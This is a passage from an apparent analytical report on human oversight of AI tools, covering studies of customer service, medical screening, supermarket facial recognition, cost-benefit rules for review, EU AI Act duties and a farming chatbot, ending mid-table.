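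### Stepping in too late at Alibaba

A check can also fail because the person acts after the damage has begun. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 647 customer-service workers at Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. An AI agent handled some standard enquiries for a randomly chosen group of workers, who supervised it while answering other customers themselves. They could take over a chat at any time. An algorithm also transferred chats to them when an enquiry was beyond the AI's abilities or the customer was getting frustrated.

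The company randomised which workers had the AI, but not which chats needed a takeover. For that question, Wang and colleagues matched each supervised chat with a similar one that a person had handled from start to finish:

| What happened in the chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers who made contact again | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
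| Algorithm flagged frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers coped well with technical problems, although those chats took longer. They did badly with customers who were already frustrated, replying more slowly, writing fewer messages and making less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think workers stopped trying because they believed these chats could not be saved.

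The algorithm tended to flag frustration late in a chat, whereas workers who acted on their own judgement stepped in earlier and got better results. Workers may have picked chats that looked easier to rescue, which could explain some of the difference. Workers initiated fewer than one in five of the takeovers, so the company relied mainly on the algorithm's flags to know when to check a chat. Each worker was handling about three chats at once, which left little time to watch the AI.

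Ratings fell almost as much when nobody stepped in, even though these customers were no more likely to make contact again. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to how the AI communicated, and a company that counted only unresolved problems would have missed it.

Workers who supervised the AI gave more attention to the enquiries they handled themselves, and ratings for those rose slightly, by 0.09 points. Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster with no clear change in quality.

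### Whether checkers lose their skill

People who check an AI need to stay good at the task it performs. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills, and cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

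The study was observational and compared two periods, so a heavier workload or healthier patients in the second period could explain some of the drop. The periods were only a few months long, so experienced doctors would have to lose their skill very quickly for skill loss to explain the whole drop. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and paid less attention without it. If so, reminding them to concentrate might help, whereas lost skill would need practice to rebuild.

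Even a real loss of skill wouldn't prove that the AI harmed patients overall, because doctors using it may find more adenomas than they did before. Lost skill is most dangerous when the AI is unavailable or misses something. Budzyń and colleagues did not test whether doctors had become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

### Facial recognition in New Zealand supermarkets

Errors that staff miss can harm customers as well as patients, as happened in 2024 when Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tried facial recognition in 25 stores. The system compared every visitor's face with a watchlist. Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future* explains that the software gave each comparison a similarity score and sent those above a threshold to two staff members to verify.

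The match threshold in the supermarket facial recognition trial was initially 90%, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, and the supermarket group later raised it to 92.5%. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025) adds that the group raised it after false matches had harmed two people. A higher threshold sends staff fewer false matches, but it also misses more people on the watchlist.

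A match score of 90% does not mean the match is 90% likely to be right. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports that the system scanned faces almost 226 million times and raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these, or 69%.

Staff approached the wrong person nine times, and in two of those cases asked the shopper to leave, according to a news report republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false matches and only nine others got past the staff, the check caught about 98% of the false matches. This would be far better than the clinicians did, perhaps because two people were comparing a photograph with a face, which is easier than judging a diagnosis.

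The 98% may be too generous, because some unconfirmed alerts could have been correct matches that staff were unable to verify. The records were also poor. Mary Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, quotes the inquiry's estimate of up to 13 cases in which staff approached someone without the required check or learned afterwards that they had the wrong person. Sagen adds 104 cases with incomplete notes, for a total of 117 potential failures. Missing notes do not prove that staff made a mistake, but in 31 of the 104 cases staff approached someone and never recorded whether the match was right.

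Foodstuffs' own early count was lower still. Consumer NZ says the group reported one misidentification and four cases where staff established a customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ counts all five as mistaken identity because the software matched the wrong person each time. To measure its catch rate, an organisation has to define a failure before the trial starts, and it shouldn't leave the counting to the people whose work is being tested.

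The Commissioner found the trial lawful, largely because of its safeguards. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's summary, *FRT Inquiry* (2025), says the software lacked training data for New Zealand's population and may not have overcome bias problems, including against Māori and Pacific people. It therefore requires human checks to reduce the remaining risk. These checks rely heavily on staff, who could be fooled by the same resemblance as the software. Sagen notes that the stores' poor records make it impossible to know how misidentifications varied by ethnicity, so nobody can tell whether the check removed any bias.

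Two checkers help most when they judge separately. If each stops 80% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% get through, compared with 20% if the second always agrees with the first.

Foodstuffs also improved other parts of the process. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the inquiry's finding that no further harmful incidents followed changes to the threshold, image quality, checking rules and training. With several changes made, the result doesn't show which mattered. Poor watchlist photographs had contributed to one serious misidentification, and better ones would have helped both the software and the people checking it.

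Staff can also introduce errors that the software did not make. In February 2026, Donaldson reported in *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* that staff at a London Sainsbury's had ejected Warren Rajah because they mistakenly believed the store's facial recognition system had flagged him. Sainsbury's blamed human error and offered him a £75 voucher. This risk will also matter to more shoppers in New Zealand, where Woolworths has begun a facial recognition trial in two Auckland stores, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026).

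### Remedies for weak checking

In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues compared several ways of combining doctors and AI on four medical tasks. Having doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's advice and then revise their judgment was not the most accurate method on any of them. Green considers judging first a promising way to counter automation bias, but this evidence is less encouraging.

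On three tasks, the most accurate method never showed the doctor the AI's answer. If the AI disagreed with the doctor, a second doctor reviewed the case without direct contact with the first, and the majority decided. Accuracy with this method was 87% for MRI scans, 89% for X-rays and 85% for endoscopy. For heart traces, accuracy was highest, at 82%, when doctors saw the AI's advice together with the case.

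The second-doctor method can work well even if the doctors are less accurate than the AI. In the earlier example, a system that was right 90% of the time and a worker who was right 80% of the time disagreed in 260 of 1,000 cases and were both right in 720. Suppose the worker is a doctor, and a second doctor is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes. The second doctor then settles 208 of the disagreements correctly, so the final answer is right in 928 cases, compared with 900 for the AI alone. This takes 260 extra readings. The gain depends heavily on the doctors' mistakes being unrelated, because a second doctor who made exactly the same mistakes as the first would leave the total at 800.

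Warning people that the advice may be wrong can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. Three AI models from different families produced the rating. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

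That is the best randomised evidence here for a remedy that an employer could add to an existing tool. The score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show how much of the gain came from catching errors. The rating could also mislead people if the models make the same mistakes, because a green light on a wrong answer gives people another reason to accept it.

Planting test errors in real work would let an employer measure how often reviewers catch errors. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and the employer plants one in every 50 cases, reviewers meet an error about every 48 cases. After 100 planted errors, the employer would know the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The experiments with physicians show that the method can reveal weak checking, but they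 lasted a single session and cannot show whether planting errors keeps people alert for months. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, and the system has to withdraw them before anyone acts on them. In a hospital, using closed cases would be safer.

Evidence for rotating staff between checking and ordinary work is indirect. Alibaba's supervisors did both jobs, and their other customers were more satisfied. Wang and colleagues argue that full-time supervisors might notice trouble sooner, but could lose touch with customers' problems and become exhausted from dealing with angry customers. The experiment did not include full-time supervisors, so it can't show which arrangement is better. The colonoscopy results are a reason to schedule some work without AI, but they don't show that doing so would restore the detection rate.

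None of these studies changed only the time people had for checking. The physicians in Pakistan averaged 12.5 minutes per case, with no patient in the room, and still accepted bad advice. More time alone may therefore do little for people who see no reason to doubt what they read. Extra time is more likely to help when a warning shows them where to look. An employer could test this by giving half its reviewers extra minutes on flagged cases.

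## Matching human review to the cost of an error

A check that catches 60% of wrong recommendations can be well worth having in a hospital pharmacy and a waste of money in a supermarket. Whether it pays depends on six numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that a recommendation is wrong (in the formula for the four outcomes, p was the chance that it was right) |
| d | The reviewer's catch rate |
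| L | The loss from acting on a wrong recommendation |
| r | The cost of reviewing one recommendation |
| f | The reviewer's false rejection rate, as a share of right recommendations |
| G | The loss from rejecting a right recommendation |

If nobody reviews the advice, the average loss per recommendation is p·L. With a reviewer, the errors that get through cost p·(1 − d)·L on average, the good advice she rejects costs (1 − p)·f·G, and her time costs r. The review therefore pays when

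p·d·L > r + (1 − p)·f·G

The left side is the loss the review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the harm it does by blocking good advice.

### A shelf order and a dose of medicine

The figures in this table are invented:

| | Shelf order | Medicine dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the advice is wrong (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Loss from wrong advice (L) | £40 | £20,000 |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | 60% |
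| False rejection rate (f) | 10% | 5% |
| Loss from rejecting right advice (G) | £10 | £100 |
| Cost of review (r) | £1 | £5 |
| Loss prevented per recommendation | £1.20 | £120 |
| Total cost of review per recommendation | £1.95 | £9.95 |

The supermarket loses 75p each time someone checks an order, even though its system makes five times as many mistakes as the hospital's. Better reviewers would hardly help, because they would have to catch 97.5% of the errors to break even. Quicker reviews might help. If staff cost £15 an hour, £1 pays for four minutes, and a check would pay for itself if it took less than one minute and caught just as many errors. The supermarket could also check only orders with more than an 8% chance of an error, where a review pays for itself.

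The hospital's check saves more than it costs unless the catch rate falls below about 5%, where it prevents £10 of loss per dose and costs £9.95. A hospital that finds its pharmacists missing half of the errors therefore has no reason to abolish the check, but it has a strong reason to improve it, because each extra percentage point on the catch rate is worth £2 per dose.

The calculation leaves out Green's main worry, that a human check encourages organisations to buy worse systems. Suppose the hospital trusts its pharmacists to catch mistakes and so accepts a tool that is wrong 2.5% of the time. The average loss with the check is then about £210 per dose, compared with £200 for a tool that is wrong 1% of the time and has no check.

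The rule also assumes that stopping a wrong recommendation avoids the whole loss. A pharmacist who rejects a wrong dose but then chooses another wrong dose has not avoided it. If that happens half the time, the benefit falls from £120 to £60, which is still well above the cost of the check. A check whose benefit only just exceeds its cost could easily end up costing more than it saves.

### When reviewers run short of time

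A reviewer with limited time should start with the cases where each minute prevents the most loss, which may not be the most dangerous ones. Suppose a pharmacist has an hour. Ten high-risk doses like the one in the example take ten minutes each to check, and 40 routine antibiotic prescriptions take a minute each. The system is wrong on 2% of the antibiotics, an error costs £2,000, and the other figures are the same.

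| | High-risk dose | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain from a check, before staff time | £115.05 | £19.10 |
| Minutes needed | 10 | 1 |
| Gain per minute | £11.51 | £19.10 |

If she checks all the antibiotics and then two of the high-risk doses, she prevents about £994 of loss. Checking six high-risk doses instead would take the same hour and prevent £690.

But this plan leaves eight high-risk doses unchecked. Checking them would take another 80 minutes, cost £40 in wages at £30 an hour, and prevent £920 of loss. The hospital should provide the extra time. Ranking cases makes the best use of limited checking time, but it can also make managers forget that they set the limit.

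Extra reviews can also make the existing ones worse. Suppose a reviewer already checks N cases, with an average chance of error p₀ and an average loss L₀, and one more case lowers the catch rate on all of them by Δd. The new case is worth adding only if

p·d·L > r + (1 − p)·f·G + N·p₀·L₀·Δd

If a manager adds 200 minor orders to the work of someone who checks 100 high-risk doses a day, and each new check gains 50p, the hospital gains £100. But if the catch rate on the high-risk doses falls from 60% to 59%, a drop nobody would notice without measuring it, the hospital loses £200.

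*Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec* reports that nurses found clinical alerts useful but grew tired of the number, especially alerts about minor changes or about patients they didn't know. One nurse who covered for colleagues admitted, "I just did the bare minimum." Penda interrupts clinicians with red alerts but lets them ignore yellow ones, which is one way to limit the demands on their attention. Another is to have somebody else read the alerts first.

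### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, an American health group, has 21 hospitals in Northern California. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor uses hospital records to estimate how likely each ward patient is to die or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. It raises an alert when the estimated risk reaches 8%. About 92 of every 100 patients at that threshold would have neither outcome in the next 12 hours, so ward staff who received every alert might soon stop paying attention.

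In a pilot at two hospitals, clinicians saw the scores on their own screens. Kaiser then removed the scores from those screens and sent the alerts to remote nurses, who monitor them day and night (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done*, 2020). A remote nurse reads the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital if the danger looks real. The rapid-response nurse must assess the patient and consult the doctor within three hours, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The system raises about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day.

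Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied an alert programme that 19 hospitals joined at different times between 2016 and 2019, so they could compare patients treated with and without it. Patients reached the alert threshold in 15,487 hospital stays after their hospital joined and in 28,462 stays before it joined. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimate that it prevented about 520 deaths a year, though the true figure could be between 209 and 831.

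They also looked for harm to patients who had not triggered an alert, since nurses who rush to one bed leave others. Mortality among these patients was 3% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Any employer that redirects staff attention should check for harm to the people who get less of it, but few studies do.

Besides the algorithm and remote screening, Kaiser gave each hospital the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses, who had no regular patients of their own, and made palliative care available all week. Escobar and colleagues found no changes in treatment that explained the lower mortality, and could not rule out a general change in hospital culture. The hospitals also did not start in a fully random order. The result supports the whole package, but we can't tell how much the remote screening contributed, because the main comparison included no hospital that sent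 alerts straight to the ward. In an earlier study that Escobar and colleagues cite, alerts based on a different score did go straight to the ward. Nurses there largely ignored them, and mortality did not change.

The filter can't help patients whom the algorithm misses. At Kaiser's threshold, the algorithm identified 49% of patients who deteriorated, so ward staff still had to notice the rest themselves. A hospital that cut its ordinary observations because it had bought an alert system could easily lose more than it gained.

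Kaiser Permanente (2026) says the programme still runs in all 21 hospitals and saves about 500 lives a year. The estimate is its own, and it is so close to the 2020 figure that it may not be new evidence. A later trial of another warning system had a stronger design. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and 0.55% of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others. The system's algorithm used what nurses had written in the records, so it depended on what staff had already noticed. Other warning systems have had mixed results.

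MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) describes a 2025 agreement between Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions that aims to give workers a voice in every phase of AI adoption. The nurses' union in the opening debate wants something similar from other hospitals, though Kaiser's agreement came years after the alert programme had spread to every site.

### What a second reviewer adds

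Some errors are costly enough to justify two reviewers. If each catches 60% of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 40% of 40% get past both, so together they catch 84%. The second reviewer adds only 24 points, and her work has to pay for itself:

p·(extra share of errors caught)·L > r + (1 − p)·(extra share of right advice rejected)·G

For the medicine dose, a second review is well worth having. Catching the extra errors is worth £48, while the review costs about £9.70. That cost covers the second reviewer's time and the rise in false rejections from 5% to 9.75% if either reviewer can stop the dose.

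The case for a second reviewer is much weaker when both reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose a third of the errors are invisible to anyone who looks only at the prescription, and each reviewer catches 90% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 66%. The second reviewer now prevents £12 of loss at the same cost of £9.70. The hospital would probably do better to give one pharmacist the patient's blood results, so that she can see some of the errors that the prescription alone doesn't show.

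The opposite rule stops the dose only if both reviewers object. If their mistakes are unrelated, false rejections fall to 0.25%, but the pair catch only 36% of the errors. This rule suits tasks where blocking good advice does more harm than letting bad advice through.

Two skilled readers can still miss many cancers in breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016 in which screening detected about 70% of cancers, although two people read the scans. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening scans of 119 Swiss women diagnosed between screening rounds. In 69% of cases, they saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. A third or fourth radiologist would probably have missed those cancers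 too.

### One radiologist or two in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial tested whether a risk score could decide which scans needed the second reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the rule:

| AI score | Risk group | Readers | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
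| 1–7 | Low | One | Score only |
| 8–9 | Intermediate | One | Score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | High | Two | Score and marks on suspicious areas |

The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra-high risk. The researchers told radiologists to recall women with these scans for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they saw the marks only after reading the scan themselves. The researchers wanted the score to make radiologists look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

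Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to two readers without AI:

| | AI-supported | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
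| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not always a benefit. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, are a better test of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, though the true effect could lie between 35% fewer and 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that the new arrangement was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

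This is the best evidence that an organisation can cut human review substantially without letting more errors through, provided it cuts in the right places. A radiologist still read every scan, and human judgement still mattered in the extra-high group, where radiologists kept false alarms down by recalling only 38.9% of the women.

However, the trial both removed the second reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader help from the AI, so it can't show that removing the second reader would be safe without that help. It also used one AI product in one country, with mostly very experienced radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a trial that went further, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and detection was at least as good as with both. The AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists,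 a gap small enough to count as no worse by the trial's standard. The review advises against averaging the results of such trials, because they addressed different questions.

### When the risk score is wrong

MASAI needed the score only to rank scans by risk. The supplier had set the software to place roughly a tenth of scans in each risk group, and in the trial 7.2% received the top score. But an employer that uses the cost rule needs p to be an actual probability. A score is well calibrated if about 1% of the recommendations it gives a 1% chance of error turn out to be wrong.

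Poor calibration can be expensive in the cases that staff don't review. For the medicine dose, review saves money when the chance of an error is above about one in 1,200. Suppose the software estimates the chance at one in 2,000 for some doses. By that estimate, a check would cost £10 and prevent an average loss of £6, so the hospital skips it. If the true chance is one in 200, the check would have prevented an average loss of £60, and the hospital loses an average of £50 on each dose it leaves unchecked.

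The only reliable remedy is to keep checking a random sample of low-risk cases. By the calculation used for staged rollouts, the hospital would need to check about 3,600 of them without finding an error before it could be reasonably confident that the true error rate was below one in 1,200. It also has to repeat these checks when the software or the mix of patients changes.

A score can also perform well on average but poorly on the cases that matter most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software from the Swedish trial on past scans. The version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the share for screen-detected cancers to 93.5% and left the share for interval cancers almost unchanged. Under the Swedish rule,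 more than half of the scans from women who later had interval cancers would go to a single reader. The Swiss results suggest that a second reader would have missed most of those cancers too, so the loss may be smaller than that share implies.

### Letting software choose who decides

Setting a threshold on a risk score assumes that people do better wherever the AI is unsure. Learning to defer avoids that assumption by training software to choose whether the AI or a person should decide each case, using records of how well each has done. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing the problem this way.

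Suppose an AI is 70% accurate on two kinds of insurance claim. Staff get 90% of the first kind right and 60% of the second. A threshold would treat both alike because the AI is equally unsure, whereas a system that has learned to defer would send staff only the first kind. In training, the software tries to reduce

(1 − g)·(person is wrong) + g·(AI is wrong)

where g is the probability that it gives the case to the AI. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds a fee for asking the expert, and asking then pays when the expected reduction in loss is larger than the fee. This is the cost rule again, with one difference. A deferred case goes to the person to decide, whereas a reviewer sees the AI's recommendation and may follow it too readily.

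The method needs data that employers seldom have. If staff never see the easy claims, nobody knows how well they would have handled them or can tell whether the software divides the work sensibly. To get this data, an employer would have to send staff some claims at random and accept the extra cost.

Most versions also assume that people never get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a report of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. Their system counts the cases a person has handled in a session and assumes that people improve a little as they warm up and then decline. If the AI is 80% accurate on a hard case, and an expert is 90% accurate when fresh but 70% when tired, the case should go to the expert in the morning and to the AI late in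 the day.

The system beat earlier methods on four sets of images, but the researchers simulated the experts and chose their fatigue curve. Real people tire at different rates and recover after breaks. The system also has to work with whatever staff are available. If fatigue is the problem, an employer should consider shorter sessions before giving the hard cases to a machine.

### Giving advice only where it helps

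An organisation can leave every decision to staff and still choose when to advise them. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) ran an online experiment in which 1,083 people each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which job the applicant wanted, and the algorithm knew the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to get 76% of the decisions right. All engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with those, but were much less certain about applicants for sales and communications jobs.

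| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| The algorithm's best prediction for every applicant | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Best prediction, with no advice for some applicants | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Advice designed for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, with no advice for some applicants | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The most successful design gave advice on everyone but left the engineers out of the calculations behind it. For one personality type, most applicants were good only because the engineers raised the average. The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring everyone of that type. The most successful design recommended rejecting them all, on the assumption that participants would hire the engineers anyway, which they mostly did. People went against this advice more often than the ordinary algorithm's but made better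 decisions, so a manager who judged the designs by adherence would have picked the wrong one.

Withholding advice in some cases improved on the ordinary algorithm but not on the redesigned one. Participants may have found the two changes too complicated together. Of the 961 who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the gains were clearer among those who understood it.

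In this experiment, the designers knew exactly what participants knew, but a hospital would have to work out what its staff know from their past decisions. Getting this wrong could be dangerous, because advice designed for selective use is worse than ordinary advice if somebody follows it blindly. A doctor could also take a blank screen to mean that all is well when the software has low confidence, so the screen should show which is the case.

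### Harms that are hard to price

Nobody can say exactly what a patient's death or a wrongful accusation costs. Often the organisation doesn't need to. The break-even loss is

L = (r + (1 − p)·f·G) / (p·d)

For the medicine dose, the check breaks even if a serious error costs about £1,660. A hospital that is sure such an error is worse than that should keep the check, whether it values the error at £20,000 or £2 million. For every 1,000 doses, the check stops six errors, delays about 50 correct doses and costs £5,000 in staff time. A committee of doctors and patients can use these figures to judge whether the check is worthwhile without putting a price on an error.

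The rule gives the wrong answer if an organisation counts only its own losses. Suppose a shop's software picks out the wrong person 5% of the time, a £4 check catches 80% of those mistakes, and the shop expects to settle each complaint with a £75 voucher. Each check prevents an average of £3 in losses, so it appears not to be worth the money. If being thrown out in front of the neighbours also harms the customer by the equivalent of £1,000, the average loss prevented rises to £43. An agency can easily make the same mistake with public benefits if it counts only the £100 it spends to correct a missed £100 payment and ignores the risk that a family may lose its home.

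An average error rate can also hide which groups are harmed most. A system that is wrong about 1% of claimants overall may be wrong about 5.5% of one tenth of them and 0.5% of the rest. If the agency applies the cost rule to the average, it could decide against reviews that this tenth badly needs. A sensible safeguard is to set a maximum error rate for each group first, review as many cases as it takes to meet it, and use the cost rule only for the remaining review time.

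### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or prioritise emergency patients, but not software that orders tinned food.

Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse it, and stop the system.

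Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

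Neither article applies to these systems yet. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

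The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve every output, so an organisation can concentrate its reviews where errors would do the most harm. It cannot drop oversight of a high-risk system just because a cost-benefit calculation favours doing so. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

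Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. A company could appoint a reviewer who is trained and has full authority to overrule the system but misses 19 out of 20 errors. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as "effective" oversight, and they will need measured catch rates to do so.

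## Advice to farmers and farm advisers

Farmers had decision support software long before AI chatbots arrived, but few used it. In 2002 the Australian agricultural scientist R. L. McCown called this "the problem of implementation", a management science term for managers' habit of ignoring the models analysts built for them. McCown thought many tools failed because they tried to replace the farmer's own way of deciding, and he saw more promise in tools that help farmers learn. Rose, Sutherland and colleagues interviewed and surveyed UK farmers and advisers for *Decision support tools for agriculture* (2016). They found that many tools were available but uptake was low, and identified 15 factors that influenced uptake, including cost, ease of use and whether a tool suited the farm.

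The reasons people give in interviews and surveys may differ from what would change their behaviour. Still, these reasons are close to those of the emergency doctors at Duke and the vending-machine workers in Tokyo, who had little to gain from advice that made extra work for them. Farms are quite different from hospitals and shops in other ways.

### Who decides and who pays

A hospital can tell its nurses which software to use, but nobody can give that order to an independent farmer. She has the final say over advice on her phone, and she bears the loss if it is wrong. An extension worker, employed by a government or charity to advise farmers, keeps her salary either way. Pethe (2026) points out in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* that a pesticide shop's sales depend on what it recommends, so the shop may even profit from bad advice. A hired dairy worker is in much the same position as a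 nurse, because an employer sets the rules and bears most of the loss.

The dispute over who should make the final decision matters less when farmers get the advice directly. But they often ask because they don't recognise the pest or disease, so they are poorly equipped to spot a wrong answer.

She also learns slowly whether the advice was any good. A supermarket sees an empty shelf within eleven days, but a maize grower has to wait for the harvest, and by then the weather has affected the result too. Suppose some advice raises yields by 5%, and a farmer tests it each season on one of two similar plots. If the difference between the plots varies by about 10 percentage points (its standard deviation) for unrelated reasons, the number of pairs she needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain is about

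(2.8 × 10 / 5)² ≈ 31

One farmer testing one pair a season would need 31 years to do that. If 31 farmers pooled their results, they could finish in one season, but they would learn only how the advice worked in that season's weather.

### How FarmerChat answers a question

FarmerChat is a chatbot from Digital Green, a nonprofit that previously spread farming advice through videos. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* reports over a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil. Farmers can type a question, speak it or send a photo of a sick plant.

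The service has worked by searching a library of vetted farming documents and having a language model write an answer from the results. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, describe a newer design, tested on questions from Bihar, India. One model, trained on expert-checked facts, lists the facts relevant to the question, for example that rice needs its first 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting. Another model turns the list into a conversational answer and adds safety precautions.

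A team of four experts, each with five to ten years' experience, corrected the reference answers. Two reviewers independently scored a fifth of the answers, and a senior agronomist settled disagreements. The team excluded answers that recommended banned pesticides or left out required safety instructions. Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on doses and application rates, but less often on questions such as timing, where the right answer depends on local conditions.

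All of this happens before a farmer asks anything. In this design, no one checks a new answer before the farmer gets it. The design does make good use of scarce experts, because about 20% of question types account for 70% of the questions, so one careful answer about urea can help thousands of farmers. But a wrong answer can also mislead thousands, whereas a careless extension worker harms only the farmers she visits.

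The training raised the share of the experts' facts that appeared in answers from 26.2% to 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model. But the share of the model's statements that matched the experts' facts fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. Statements without a match may be extra detail rather than errors. Singh and colleagues accept this trade-off because they consider a missing precaution riskier than a slightly imprecise recommendation. That seems reasonable for general advice about growing maize, but an answer that gives the wrong pesticide dose could easily be worse than one that leaves the dose out.

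On 200 pesticide questions, the new design contradicted the experts about three times, and untrained models did so about six times. Each version gave a dose of more than twice the recommended amount at most twice. But by the arithmetic for staged rollouts, two such errors in 200 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

Performance also varied widely between topics. On a score that combines completeness and precision, the trained model averaged 61.1% on irrigation but only 22.7% on when to harvest vegetables, which depends on the variety, the weather and the market. An organisation that tested the tool only on irrigation would learn very little about its advice on harvesting tomatoes.

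### What farmers did with the answers

The research firm 60 Decibels interviewed 450 Kenyan users by phone in July and August 2025. Its interviewers could see each farmer's last three questions but not the chatbot's answers. They asked what the farmer had done, and the firm later compared this with what FarmerChat had recommended. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) gives these results, from which the last row follows:

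| Step | Share of the 450 farmers |
|---|---|
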